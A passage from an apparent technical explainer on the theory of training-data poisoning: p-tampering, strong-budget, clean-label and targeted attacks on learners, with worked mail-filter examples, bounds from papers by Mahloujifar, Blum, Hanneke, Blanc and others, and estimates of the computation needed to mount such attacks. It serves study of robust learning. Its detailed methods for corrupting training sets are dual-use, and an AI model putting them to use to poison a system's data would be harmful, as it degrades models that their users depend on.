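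Randomizing a learner can narrow the range of its expected loss, but often makes it less accurate. Suppose a second mail filter picks one of its 1,000 training messages at random and copies that message's label. Its probability of error on the ambiguous message equals the proportion of junk in its training set. The table compares it with the majority filter when the adversary inserts junk wherever she can, which is the best attack on both.

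| Filter | Junk at the source | Error without attack | Error with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 percent | 0.487 | 0.999 |
| Random copy | 50 percent | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Majority | 40 percent | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 |
| Random copy | 40 percent | 0.400 | 0.460 |

When junk and wanted mail are equally common, random copying greatly reduces the harm from the attack. The variance of its expected loss is only 0.00025, so the ideal attack's formula gives a gain of less than 0.00003. The actual gain is 0.05, almost two thousand times as much. The same figures apply to a filter that reports the proportion of junk in its data as a score between 0 and 1, if the loss is the score's distance from the correct value of 0.

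With 40 percent junk, random copying is by far the worse choice, even under attack. Its variance is still tiny, but only because the filter is about equally unreliable after nearly every training set. The majority filter's variance is even lower here because it almost never fails. Wanted messages outnumber junk by about 200 in an honest training set, and the adversary cuts that lead to about 80, which is usually still enough for the filter to give the right answer.

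## What can still be learned under p-tampering?

The general attacks raise the failure probability of any learner whose failure depends on its data, but that probability can still approach zero as the training set grows. With 100 examples and p = 0.1, the best attack on the rare-example learner raises its failure probability from 0.048 to 0.065. With 1,000 examples, the same attack makes failure about 22 times as likely, but the probability only rises from 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

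For this learner, μ = 0.97ⁿ, so the bound μ^(1−p) is 0.97 raised to the power (1 − p)·n, which is the failure probability with (1 − p)·n clean examples. An adversary with p = 0.1 therefore does about as much harm as someone who deletes a tenth of the data, and the learner's owner can compensate by collecting 112 examples instead of 100.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a similar result for most realizable problems that are PAC learnable without an attack. Under tampering, the learner needs more examples but can still learn.

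### Learning by elimination

A hypothesis is consistent with a training set if it labels every example in the set correctly. Many learners discard every hypothesis that contradicts an example and output any one that remains. Valiant's original method for learning monomials, which are rules that require several conditions to hold at once, works this way.

Mahloujifar and colleagues define special PAC learnability to describe the problems on which elimination works. A realizable problem is special (ε(n), δ(n))-PAC learnable if, for every distribution in the problem, with probability at least 1 − δ(n), every hypothesis in the class that is consistent with all n training examples has risk at most ε(n). Ordinary PAC learnability requires only that some learner finds a good hypothesis.

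Suppose that the class contains 1,000 hypotheses, and let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A hypothesis with risk above 0.05 agrees with a random clean example with probability below 0.95, so it agrees with all of n clean examples with probability below 0.95ⁿ, which is less than e^(−0.05n). Since there are at most 1,000 such hypotheses, the probability that any of them agrees with all n examples is at most 1,000·e^(−0.05n). With 231 clean examples, this bound is 0.0096, which is below δ.

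### Why the untouched examples are enough

Mahloujifar and colleagues first prove their result (Theorem 21 of the 2018 paper) for a slightly different adversary, the weak p-budget attacker. She chooses which examples to replace, up to p·n of the n, but must decide whether to replace each one before seeing it. She may know everything that came earlier.

The proof first shows that the examples the attacker leaves alone are still independent draws from D. Her decision about place i can depend only on earlier events and her own random choices, and the honest example dᵢ is independent of all of these. So if she leaves the place alone, dᵢ still has the distribution D, whatever the earlier untouched examples were. Similarly, a gambler who must announce before each toss whether it will count cannot change the odds of the tosses that count.

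At least (1 − p)·n examples remain untouched, and the first (1 − p)·n of them form an ordinary honest training set. The proof uses a fixed number because the adversary could otherwise make the count of untouched examples depend on their contents. This step would fail for a strong p-budget attacker, who sees each example before deciding whether to change it and could overwrite only the informative ones.

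With probability at least 1 − δ((1 − p)·n), the untouched examples contradict every hypothesis with risk above ε((1 − p)·n). The replacements cannot make such a hypothesis consistent with the full training set, since it still contradicts the untouched examples. They also cannot rule out the hypothesis with zero risk, because it agrees with every pair in the support of D. The learner therefore always finds a consistent hypothesis, and with the stated probability its risk is at most ε((1 − p)·n).

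So the problem is special PAC learnable under the attack, with ε((1 − p)·n) and δ((1 − p)·n) in place of ε(n) and δ(n). If the learner works by elimination, the adversary can at most waste the places she controls, for instance by repeating an example the learner already has.

### From a fixed budget to random control

A p-tampering adversary has no fixed budget and may control more than her average of p·m out of m examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent random variables strays far from its expected value. For any margin q above 0 with p + q below 1, it shows that she controls more than (p + q)·m places with probability at most e^(−2mq²). Otherwise, she is a special case of a weak (p + q)-budget attacker, because her places are picked at random, independently of the examples in them.

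The learner can therefore fail in two ways: the adversary gets too many places, or the untouched examples happen to be unrepresentative. Adding the two probabilities gives Theorem 22, under which the problem is special PAC learnable with

ε′(m) = ε((1 − p − q)·m) and δ′(m) = δ((1 − p − q)·m) + e^(−2mq²).

For the class of 1,000 hypotheses, let p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. The learner needs 231 untouched examples, so it needs 231/0.7 = 330 examples in all. The adversary controls 66 of these on average, and the calculation allows for up to 99. The chance that she controls more than 99 is at most e^(−6.6), or 0.0014, and the total failure probability is about 0.011. With 335 examples, the total falls below 0.01.

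A more direct calculation for finite classes needs no margin. Each training example is honest with probability 0.8, regardless of what came before. If a hypothesis has risk above 0.05, each example is therefore an honest counterexample to it with probability above 0.04. The chance that any such hypothesis is consistent with all m examples is at most 1,000·e^(−0.04m), which is below 0.01 for m = 288. This is the number of examples needed without tampering divided by 0.8, as with the rare-example learner.

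A fast algorithm that finds consistent hypotheses on clean data also learns under p-tampering. It does not need the value of p or any indication that an attack is happening.

The theorem doesn't protect every PAC learner. For example, a mail filter might eliminate hypotheses in the usual way but break down if more than 5 percent of its training messages are identical. It almost never fails on varied mail, but an adversary with p = 0.1 can insert the same genuine message at every opportunity, and with a large training set the filter nearly always breaks down. The problem is still learnable with a different filter.

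### The damage that wrong labels do

Under malicious noise, extra data can't always make up for the attack. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can reliably achieve a risk below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. A simplified version of their argument uses two rules that disagree on only one kind of message, which makes up a fraction ε of all mail. One rule labels these messages as junk and the other labels them as wanted.

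The adversary controls each place with probability β and always inserts a message of the disputed kind with the wrong label. Correctly labelled messages of this kind then arrive at a rate of (1 − β)·ε, and wrongly labelled ones at a rate of β. The two rates are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε). At that value, the learner sees the disputed kind labelled as junk half of the time and as wanted half of the time, whichever rule is true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess has a risk of ε.

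For ε = 0.05, the critical noise rate is 1/21. At that rate, on average, one of every 21 examples comes from the adversary and one of the 20 honest examples is of the disputed kind.

Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this attacker does not need to see the examples she replaces. She would be a weak p-budget attacker if she used correct labels. Under p-tampering, she can never contradict an honest message of the disputed kind and can at best insert other messages. Honest messages of that kind still arrive at a rate of (1 − p)·ε, and the learner needs only one to settle the question.

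The table compares the two kinds of attack. The middle column gives the number of examples needed, by the direct calculation, for the class of 1,000 hypotheses with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The last column gives the risk that no learner can reliably get below under malicious noise at the same rate, however much data it has.

| Share of places controlled | Examples needed under p-tampering | Limit on risk under malicious noise |
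|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 256 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 288 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 461 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 23,026 | 1.00 |

A malicious adversary who controls each example with probability one half can make the data for any yes-or-no classification worthless by reversing the label of every example she controls. Each label is then correct with probability one half, whatever the message. A p-tampering adversary would have to control every example to prevent learning altogether, because for any constant p below 1 the number of untouched examples increases without limit as the training set grows.

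### When no hypothesis is perfect

The proof uses realizability to eliminate hypotheses. If even the best hypothesis makes errors, a learner can't discard a hypothesis for contradicting one example. It has to compare error rates, and the adversary's examples change those rates. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open in which settings their results hold without realizability.

A small example shows that they can't hold in general. Suppose all messages look the same, and either 37.5 percent or 62.5 percent of them are junk. The best label is "wanted" in the first case and "junk" in the second, with a risk of 0.375 either way. An adversary with p = 0.2 inserts junk in the first case, which raises its share to 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 = 0.5. In the second case she inserts wanted mail, which lowers the share of junk to 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

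The training data now look the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the learner picks the wrong label at least half of the time. When it does, its risk is 0.625, which is 0.25 above the best possible. More data would not help. The excess risk equals p/(1 − p), which is also the limit for malicious noise at the same rate.

Learning is still possible when the risks of two hypotheses differ by more than p/(1 − p), because the adversary then cannot reverse their order in a large training set. This is why the majority filter from the previous section was safe when 40 percent of the mail was junk. The two labels had risks of 0.4 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2, and at p = 0.1 the adversary can overcome a gap of only about 0.11.

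### When the attacker has one test point in mind

A hypothesis with a risk of 0.05 is wrong about one message in twenty, and a targeted attacker may be able to make sure that the message she chose is one of them. She can steer the learner to a different consistent hypothesis for each message she might target. The learner might have a low risk after every attack and still be wrong about nearly every message an attacker chooses.

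*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the learner looks for an interval between 0 and 1 that contains all positive points. Suppose that the true interval is empty, so every training example is negative. A learner that outputs the longest open interval without a training example is consistent, and its risk shrinks as the data fill the line. But for any test point that is not in the training set, an attacker can make the gap around it the longest by adding negative points to all the other gaps. A learner that outputs the shortest interval covering the positive examples, or no interval if there are none, does not have this weakness.

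An attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples but cannot remove any has different powers from a p-tampering adversary, but one limit applies to both. A learner that always picks a hypothesis that fits its training examples can only be wrong on points where some such hypothesis is wrong. If these points together make up a small share of the distribution, a targeted attacker has few test points to choose from.

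For a finite class, this is enough to protect the learner. Suppose the class has 1,000 hypotheses and the untouched examples eliminate every one with a risk above 0.05/1,000. The error regions of the remaining hypotheses together cover at most 5 percent of the distribution, so an attacker can succeed on at most 5 percent of test points. But this requires a thousand times as much data, or about 288,000 examples at p = 0.2.

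The argument breaks down for linear separators, which use a straight line, a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions to divide the instances into two classes. Suppose that all honest examples lie on a circle and carry the same label. A straight line can cut off the stretch of circle between any two neighbouring training examples. A separator that uses this line is consistent and has a tiny risk, but it is wrong on the whole stretch. At every point on the circle except the training examples, at least one such separator is wrong.

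Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can protect linear separators in two or more dimensions from their attacker. In the three-dimensional version of their proof, the honest examples are all positive and lie on a circle on the surface of a sphere. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first at her test point, and adds an equal number of negative examples on it. These labels are correct, because the true plane separates the two circles except at the point where they touch. The learner can't tell which circle the honest examples came from. The test point is positive if they came from the first circle and negative if they came from the second, so the learner is wrong half of the time.

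The attack also works under p-tampering. A source can give every other point on the sphere a probability too small to matter in a training set of a given size, so that its support includes the false circle. With p = 1/2, an adversary who always inserts points from the false circle produces the same even mixture of the two circles.

For a smaller p, the source can produce a point on the real circle with probability p/(1 − p) and otherwise repeat one uninformative example, which all the candidate separators label alike. An extra dimension makes room for this example. Points on the real and false circles are then equally common again. At p = 0.2, a quarter of test examples lie on the real circle, and the adversary can make the learner misclassify each of them half of the time. No amount of data lowers this error. Mahloujifar and colleagues had asked whether their positive results extend to targeted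 attacks, and they do not for linear separators with an arbitrary distribution.

This construction places the examples at the boundary. If the two classes are at least some distance apart, a learner can cover the space with balls smaller than that distance and label each ball by any training example in it. Blum and colleagues use this method against their attacker. It also works under p-tampering for any p below 1, because the untouched examples land in all but the least likely balls and the adversary cannot insert a wrong label. But the number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension. For instances in a ball of radius 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the classes, Blum and colleagues' bound on the number of small balls in ten dimensions is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. They prove that no learner can avoid exponential growth against their attacker.

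### Learning by vote

Later work studied targeted attackers who may replace examples with any others, including wrongly labelled ones. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) that every PAC learnable problem remains learnable if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Their learner divides the data into groups, trains a separate hypothesis on each group and takes a majority vote.

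With a million examples and 100 replacements, for instance, the learner can use 10,000 groups of 100 examples and predict by majority vote among the groups. The attacker can spoil at most 100 groups, so she can change the result only where the vote is already close. The user can also use the size of the majority to compute a certificate, a number of replacements that could not have changed the prediction.

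An attacker who controls a constant share of the data can do far more harm. Gao and colleagues proved that, for some distributions, she can push the targeted error of any PAC learner for linear separators arbitrarily close to 1, however small her share. She reverses the labels in a small region around the test point and in a matching region on the opposite side, so that the altered data fit a different separator. A learner that could learn this separator from unaltered data will also learn it from the altered data. A p-tampering adversary can't use this attack because the attack requires false labels.

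In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found the lowest possible error when the attacker may replace a share η of the examples. In the realizable case, it is proportional to d·η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of instances that the hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. Their learner also takes a vote, but it uses groups of a fixed size, about 1/(7η) examples each. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, it trains about 700 hypotheses on 143 examples each. The attacker can replace 100 examples, so it can affect at most 100 of those hypotheses.

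Gao and colleagues' result about linear separators does not contradict this, because it covers only learners whose error on clean data tends to zero. The error of Hanneke and colleagues' learner levels off even without an attack, because when it receives more data, it adds groups without making them larger. The benefit is that it never learns the fine detail that the other attack imitates.

Without realizability, their learner's error is at most a constant multiple of the best hypothesis's risk, plus a term proportional to d·η. They also proved that a deterministic learner cannot in general achieve error below about twice the best risk, but left open whether a randomized one can. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies the best achievable rates in this setting and the role of randomness.

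The voting learner also limits the harm from targeted p-tampering in the realizable case. Except with probability e^(−2nq²), a p-tampering adversary controls at most a fraction p + q of the examples, which makes her a restricted version of the attacker Hanneke and colleagues consider. Her success rate is therefore at most a constant times d·(p + q), plus e^(−2nq²). The attack with two circles shows that an error proportional to p is sometimes unavoidable for linear separators in a fixed dimension. A non-targeted adversary with the same control cannot force such an error, because with enough data every consistent separator has a risk arbitrarily close to zero.

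## What changes if the attacker chooses which examples to alter?

Learning by elimination relies on the untouched examples being a fair sample from the source. The strong p-budget attacker, whom Mahloujifar and colleagues also studied, can spoil that sample because she sees each example before deciding whether to alter it. The order of events and the rule about replacements stay the same, but she may alter any examples she likes, up to p·n of them. Examples she inspects but leaves alone don't count toward this limit.

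Against the rare-example learner with n = 100 and p = 0.1, the attacker can change ten examples, and an honest training set contains only three rare ones on average. She replaces each rare example as it arrives. The learner then fails unless the source produces more than ten rare examples, which happens in about two of every 10,000 training sets. The table compares her with adversaries who also get ten examples to change, exactly or on average, but without seeing those examples first.

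| How the adversary gets her places | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| She fixes ten places before any data arrive | 0.0645 |
| She controls each place with probability 0.1 | 0.0648 |
| She picks ten places as she goes, without seeing the current example | 0.0645 |
| She picks up to ten places after seeing each example | 0.9998 |

Even with a budget of three changes, the strong attacker would raise the failure probability from 0.048 to 0.65.

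### Adaptive corruption in coin tossing

The definition comes from research on coin tossing. In the earlier protocols, the adversary picks the k parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary picks them during the protocol, after seeing some of the messages. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park defined strong adaptive corruption, in which the adversary reads a party's message before anyone else receives it and then decides whether to corrupt that party and change the message.

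An adversary who reads each message before deciding whether to corrupt it can choose the direction of the bias. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz studied adaptive adversaries who must decide before reading the message. According to Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, such an adversary can almost fix the result of any protocol in which n parties send one message each, by corrupting about √n of them, but she may have to accept whichever result is easier to force. In the rare-example problem, one blind change guarantees success, but even ten hardly raise the chance of failure, so a poisoner who wants failure needs to see the examples first.

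### Hiding the examples that matter

The rare-example learner is only one learner, and a different one might do better on the same data. Theorem 23 of the 2018 p-tampering paper gives a problem on which every learner suffers. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let there be k = ⌈2/p⌉ instances, all equally likely, and let the class contain every way of labelling them with 0 or 1. For p = 0.1 there are 20 instances. Without an attack, the learner can simply memorize the labels, and 149 examples are enough to show it every instance with probability 0.99.
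2. Consider two possible target rules. The rule c₀ labels every instance 0. The rule c₁ does the same, except that it labels the last instance 1.
3. The attacker replaces every appearance of the last instance with the one before it, labelled 0, until her budget runs out. This label is correct under both rules.
4. The last instance appears n/k times on average, which is at most half of her budget of p·n. By a Chernoff bound, she runs out with probability at most e^(−n/(3k)). For p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is about one in 17 million.
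5. If she does not run out, the last instance never appears in the training set, and the data have the same distribution under both rules. If a fair coin decides which rule is the target, the learner labels the last instance wrongly half of the time.
6. A wrong label there means a risk of at least 1/k. The average risk is therefore at least (1 − e^(−n/(3k)))/(2k). For p = 0.1, this bound rises towards 1/40 as the sample grows, so more data cannot bring the risk down to zero.

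Under at least one of the two rules, the learner has a risk of 0.05 or more about half of the time. No learner can therefore meet the PAC standard here with ε below 0.05 and δ clearly below one half. (The published proof remarks that the attacker does nothing if the target is c₀. This is a slip: she must remove the last instance under both rules, because if it appeared with the label 0, the learner would know that the target was c₀.)

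The attack alters about 5 percent of the sample, half of what the adversary could alter on average under p-tampering. But it fails under p-tampering because she controls each appearance of the last instance with a probability of only 10 percent. About 90 percent of the revealing examples therefore survive, and the learner needs only one. With 1,000 examples, the chance that none survives is 0.955^1000, or about 10⁻²⁰.

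Theorem 23 rules out arbitrarily low risk, but a learner can still keep its risk close to p. A hypothesis with risk r contradicts about r·n of the n honest examples, and the attacker must change all of those to keep it consistent with the training set. If r is clearly above p, she cannot change that many. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses and p = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2,303 examples are enough for elimination to reach a risk of at most 0.15 with probability 0.99. More data can lower that bound on the risk towards 0.1.

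### Why about √n changes can be enough

The attacker in Theorem 23 alters a fixed share of the data. For many other failures, a share that shrinks towards zero is enough.

A simple case is the majority filter trained on 1,000 messages from a source that is half junk and half wanted mail. The number of junk messages has a standard deviation of about 16, so most training sets are within a few dozen messages of a majority of either kind. An attacker who turns the first 38 wanted messages into junk makes the filter fail 99 percent of the time. With 100,000 messages, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, so she needs 369 changes, or 0.4 percent of the data, for the same failure rate.

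Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. They used concentration of measure, the tendency of a function of many independent variables to stay near its average when no single variable affects it much.

Let g(S) be the smallest number of examples an attacker must replace, using only examples from the support, to turn the training set S into one on which the learner fails. Changing one example changes g by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, g falls below its average, a, by t or more with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for g exceeding a by t or more.

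The learner fails without an attack exactly when g = 0, which is a below the average. So μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and rearranging gives

a ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ)/2).

An attacker who always makes the smallest sufficient set of changes causes failure every time, and this bounds the number of changes she makes on average. If she has a fixed budget instead, let γ be the chance of the learner's success that she is willing to accept. Except with probability γ, g exceeds its average by no more than √(n·ln(1/γ)/2). The sum of the two square roots is at most

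√(n·ln(1/(μ·γ))),

so a budget of this size raises the failure probability from μ to at least 1 − γ. For μ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the attacker needs at most 275 changes among 10,000 examples, or 2,756 among a million. The bound covers both targeted and non-targeted attacks, and all the labels stay correct.

The attack can work even when the failure is initially extremely unlikely, because the budget depends on μ only through its logarithm. Suppose a learner with 10,000 examples fails once in 10⁴⁰ training sets. An attacker who can choose a tenth of the examples and alter them can make it fail 99 percent of the time. For p-tampering with p = 0.1, the general guarantee is only that an attacker can raise that probability to 10⁻³⁶.

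The same formula limits how robust a learner can be. If a deterministic learner still succeeds at least half of the time after an attacker alters 1 percent of a million examples, its probability of failure without an attack must be at most 2·e^(−100), or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Elimination can be this reliable when failure means high risk, but an error on one particular test point is usually much more likely. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that standard PAC arguments seldom bring the probability of such an error below one over a polynomial in n, which leaves the learner open to attacks that change roughly √n examples.

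### Finding the changes in polynomial time

The attacker in this proof sees the whole training set before she acts, and she may need exponential time to find the nearest set on which the learner fails. Trying random changes does not help much. If she replaces 32 random messages in the mail filter's training set with fresh draws, the number of junk messages typically changes by about four. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proved that any general method that chooses in advance all the training sets it will try needs exponentially many of them.

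Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already found a polynomial-time attack that works online, without knowledge of later examples. The attacker follows the partial average, f̂. She alters an example if some replacement would raise f̂ by at least a threshold λ, or if the honest example would lower it by at least λ. In either case she inserts the example with the highest partial average she can find. Changes smaller than λ at the other places largely cancel out. To raise the failure probability from μ to ρ, she makes on average at most

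(2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes.

The factor 1/μ makes the bound weaker as μ shrinks. Small unfavourable moves can add up to about λ·√n, so the attacker must set the threshold λ well below μ/√n or risk reducing the learner's chance of failure to zero. A lower threshold makes her alter more examples. Once μ is down to about 1/√n, the bound exceeds n, so it no longer limits how many of the n examples she alters.

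Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring changes in the partial average f̂ as ratios. The attacker now intervenes if a replacement can multiply f̂ by e^λ or more, or if the honest example would divide it by e^λ or more. With an additive threshold of 0.1, the attacker would let a rare first example through because it lowers f̂ by only 0.048, even though this takes f̂ to zero and makes failure impossible. Measured as a ratio, a fall to zero is infinitely large, so the new attack always prevents it.

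To count her changes, Etesami and colleagues track ln(1/f̂). It starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0, because an attacker who knows the exact partial averages always reaches a failure. On average, each change accounts for a decrease of at least λ, while chance can add at most λ²/2 at each place. If K is the number of changes, this gives

λ·E(K) ≤ ln(1/μ) + n·λ²/2,

and the best choice of λ yields E(K) ≤ √(2n·ln(1/μ)). This is exactly twice the bound for the attacker who sees everything in advance. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 examples and μ = 0.05.

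| Attack | What the attacker sees | Bound on average changes | Failure probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The whole training set | 122 | 1 |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Examples so far | 9,207 | 0.99 |
| Etesami and colleagues, exact partial averages | Examples so far | 245 | 1 |

A real attacker has to estimate the partial averages, and her estimates of their ratios are unreliable when f̂ is close to zero. The polynomial-time version therefore stops if f̂ falls below a cutoff, which rarely happens because the attack prevents large drops. It reaches a failure probability of 1 − γ with a fixed budget proportional to √(n·ln(1/(μ·γ))). Its running time is polynomial in n/(μ·γ), so it is fast only if the original failure probability μ is at least one over some polynomial in n. It cannot target a failure that happens once in 10⁴⁰ training sets, because the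 attacker would almost certainly never see that failure in her trial runs.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists had already compared corrupting random examples with corrupting chosen ones, for adversaries who may use wrong labels. In the malicious noise model, the adversary can corrupt only a random subset of the examples. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. At noise rate η, the number of examples she may corrupt follows the same binomial distribution in both models.

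Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, give the lowest risk that a deterministic hypothesis can generally achieve as η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. For η = 0.1, these are 0.11 and 0.2. As an example of the second figure, if a disputed kind of message makes up 20 percent of all mail, a nasty adversary can use her 10 percent to reverse the labels on half of those messages. The learner can then only guess the right label for that kind of message, and a wrong guess gives a risk of 0.2.

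A learner with unlimited computing time can get within a constant factor of these limits by choosing the hypothesis that agrees with the most examples. When wrong labels are allowed, letting the attacker choose which examples to alter therefore roughly doubles the risk the learner can achieve. The difference is far greater when labels must be correct, because the achievable risk rises from zero under p-tampering to a level proportional to p under strong p-budget attacks.

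For learners that must run in polynomial time, Blanc and colleagues found that how much worse nasty noise is than malicious noise depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution. If it does, nasty noise is hardly worse. A class that such learners can learn to risk ε under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise, to a risk of about ε·(1 − η) + η. A nasty adversary differs from a malicious one mainly in that it can remove honest examples, but this has the same effect as changing the distribution they come from, and the learner already has to cope with any distribution.

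The nasty adversary also knows the whole sample. Blanc and colleagues handle this with a theorem that Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved for a wide range of attacks in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. An adaptive adversary sees the data before corrupting them, while an oblivious one must decide in advance how to distort the distribution. If a learner withstands the oblivious adversary with n examples, it can withstand the adaptive one by collecting a much larger sample and training on n examples picked from it at random. The sample size proven sufficient grows like n⁴, so the theorem is more useful as a theoretical guarantee than as a practical method.

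### Do these results hold for correct labels?

Blanc and Valiant's framework assigns a cost to every possible replacement, and it can ban wrong labels by making their cost infinite. Under this ban, an oblivious adversary can only shift the distribution of instances, by at most p in statistical distance. An ordinary PAC learner that works for every distribution has a risk of at most ε on the shifted distribution, and so at most ε + p on the true one. Their theorem then implies that random subsampling can protect such a learner against strong p-budget attacks, with a risk of about ε + p. Theorem 23 shows that some loss proportional to p is unavoidable.

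Subsampling also weakens attacks that alter about √n examples. Suppose the majority filter has a million messages. An attacker who turns 1,164 wanted messages into junk makes it fail 99 percent of the time. If the filter instead votes with 1,000 messages picked at random after the attack, only about one of them has been altered, and the filter fails 52 percent of the time. This is consistent with the concentration bound because the bound assumes a deterministic learner. If the attacker knew in advance which 1,000 messages the filter would use, she could alter 38 of them and succeed again.

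The outcome is very different for a learner that only has to handle one fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, the malicious noise rate that efficient learners can tolerate may exceed the nasty noise rate they can tolerate by any constant factor. In their construction, the labels of some instances encode a secret key that determines the other labels. A malicious adversary can add a false copy of a key example, but the true copy remains, so the learner can detect the contradiction and distrust that part of the key. A nasty adversary can replace the true copy, leaving no contradiction to detect. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory pairs of examples, because they don't use contradictions to identify unreliable parts of the key.

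Their proof uses wrong labels, but a simpler version of the construction gives a gap for correct labels. Suppose a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm without the key, determines the labels of 99 percent of the instances. The other 1 percent spell out the key, with each bit repeated over many instances. Under p-tampering, the learner still receives genuine key instances, and the adversary cannot contradict them, so the learner can recover the key and predict every label. A strong attacker who can alter 2 percent of the examples can replace every key instance with an ordinary, correctly labelled one. An efficient learner then cannot achieve accuracy noticeably above 50.5 percent. With unlimited time, the learner could test every possible key against the remaining labels and recover the rule.

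## Could anyone run such an attack on a real training set?

Mahloujifar and colleagues call their attacks efficient because they run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of training examples, the length of an example and the precision the attacker wants. This count assumes the attacker can, in a single step, draw an honest example from the source or evaluate the attacked function f on any training set. But to evaluate f, she has to train the learner on that set and check whether it fails. Training might take a second for a simple mail filter and can take months for a large language model.

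A targeted attacker can check whether a hypothesis fails on her one test example. A non-targeted attacker has to estimate the hypothesis's risk, and in the 2018 proof she does this by testing it on at least 20,000·n/ε² fresh examples. With n = 100 training examples and ε = 0.01, each evaluation takes at least 20 billion examples. The number is so high because the proof keeps the total chance of a misleading estimate below e⁻ⁿ. A real attacker could use fewer examples if she accepted a higher chance of error.

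### One training run per decision

The resetting attack that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody published in 2017 as "one-rejection sampling" requires the least computation of the general attacks. For each position in the training set that she controls, the adversary needs only one trial, in which she fills in the rest of the set with honest draws and trains the learner once.

With n = 100 and p = 0.1, the attacker needs about ten training runs. She doesn't need to know p, because her decisions don't depend on it. The guarantee holds as long as her chance of controlling each example is at least p.

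In the conference paper, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody claimed that the guaranteed gain was 2p/(3 + 4p) times the variance of f. In the full version, they corrected this to p/(3 + 5p), about half as much at p = 0.1, but did not change the attack.

Trial runs also use up honest data. To fill a trial set, the adversary needs 100 draws at the first place and one at the last, so ten trials take about 500 examples, five times as many as the learner receives. This ratio grows with the training set. With a million examples and p = 0.1, she would need 100,000 training runs and about 50 billion honest examples. The estimate that a p-resetting attacker needs a pool of only (1 + p)·n examples leaves out those used in trials. She could reuse a smaller pool, but the proofs assume fresh draws.

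### What a larger gain costs

Rejection sampling repeats until a trial succeeds. For a yes-or-no failure, this takes an average of 1/f̂ training runs, where f̂ is the partial average before the draw. If f̂ is 0.05, that is about 20 runs.

The adversary uses most of her training runs after the learner can no longer fail. Against the rare-example learner with p = 0.1, she needs an average of about 37 runs in total at the places where she can still succeed. But once a rare example has arrived at a place she doesn't control, every try is unsuccessful, and she stops only when she reaches her limit. On average, 6.5 of her ten places come after that point. With a limit of 10,000 tries per place, she uses about 65,000 training runs on them, unless she understands the learner well enough to give up sooner.

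The limit in the general theorem is much higher. Mahloujifar and colleagues set it at 16·ln(2n/ε)/(ε²μ²) tries per position to keep the total loss in the expected value of f to at most ε. That is more than 600 million tries per position for n = 100, μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

The 2018 p-tampering attack must estimate the partial averages because its rejection rule depends on them. Mahloujifar and colleagues compute each estimate from 10·ln(2/ξ)/ξ² random completions, where ξ is the error they allow. For ξ = 0.01, this is about 530,000 training runs per estimate. That is more than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 26,500 runs when f lies between 0 and 1.

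The ideal version of this attack can reject candidates indefinitely, and each new candidate requires another estimate. The polynomial-time version therefore stops after a fixed number of rejections and inserts a fresh draw. This cutoff has little effect. With p = 0.1, the chance of 16 rejections in a row is below one in 28,000, and stopping there changes the probability of any example at that place by less than 0.001 percent.

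Errors in the estimates are a bigger problem because they can compound. Each error slightly changes the probabilities at one place, and the probability of a whole training set is a product over all n places. An error of 1 percent at each place compounds to about 10 percent over ten places, but over a thousand it could multiply a probability by more than 20,000. The proof therefore sets ξ roughly proportional to 1/n. The number of runs per estimate then grows roughly like n², and the number of controlled places grows like n, so the attack needs about eight times as many training runs when the training set doubles.

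Even for n = 100, an error of 0.01 is too large, because the ideal attack gains only 0.005 against the rare-example learner. If we follow the proof's inequalities literally and aim for a total error of 0.001, a single estimate takes hundreds of trillions of training runs. The proof only had to show that the amount of computation is polynomial, so this figure is a poor guide to what a careful attacker would need.

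The table compares the three attacks on the rare-example learner with n = 100 and p = 0.1.

| Attack | Training runs at a controlled place | Must she know p? | Failure probability (0.0476 without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-rejection sampling | 1 | No | 0.0523 |
| 2018 attack | About 1.6 million with ξ = 0.01 | Yes | 0.0526 with exact averages |
| Repeated rejection sampling | 21 at the first place, 1 at the last, more if failure is impossible | No | 0.0648 |

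The 2018 attack is valuable mainly for its proof. An attacker with limited computing power would do nearly as well with one-rejection sampling, and she would get more from repeated rejection sampling if she could do the extra runs.

### Which training sets fit the model?

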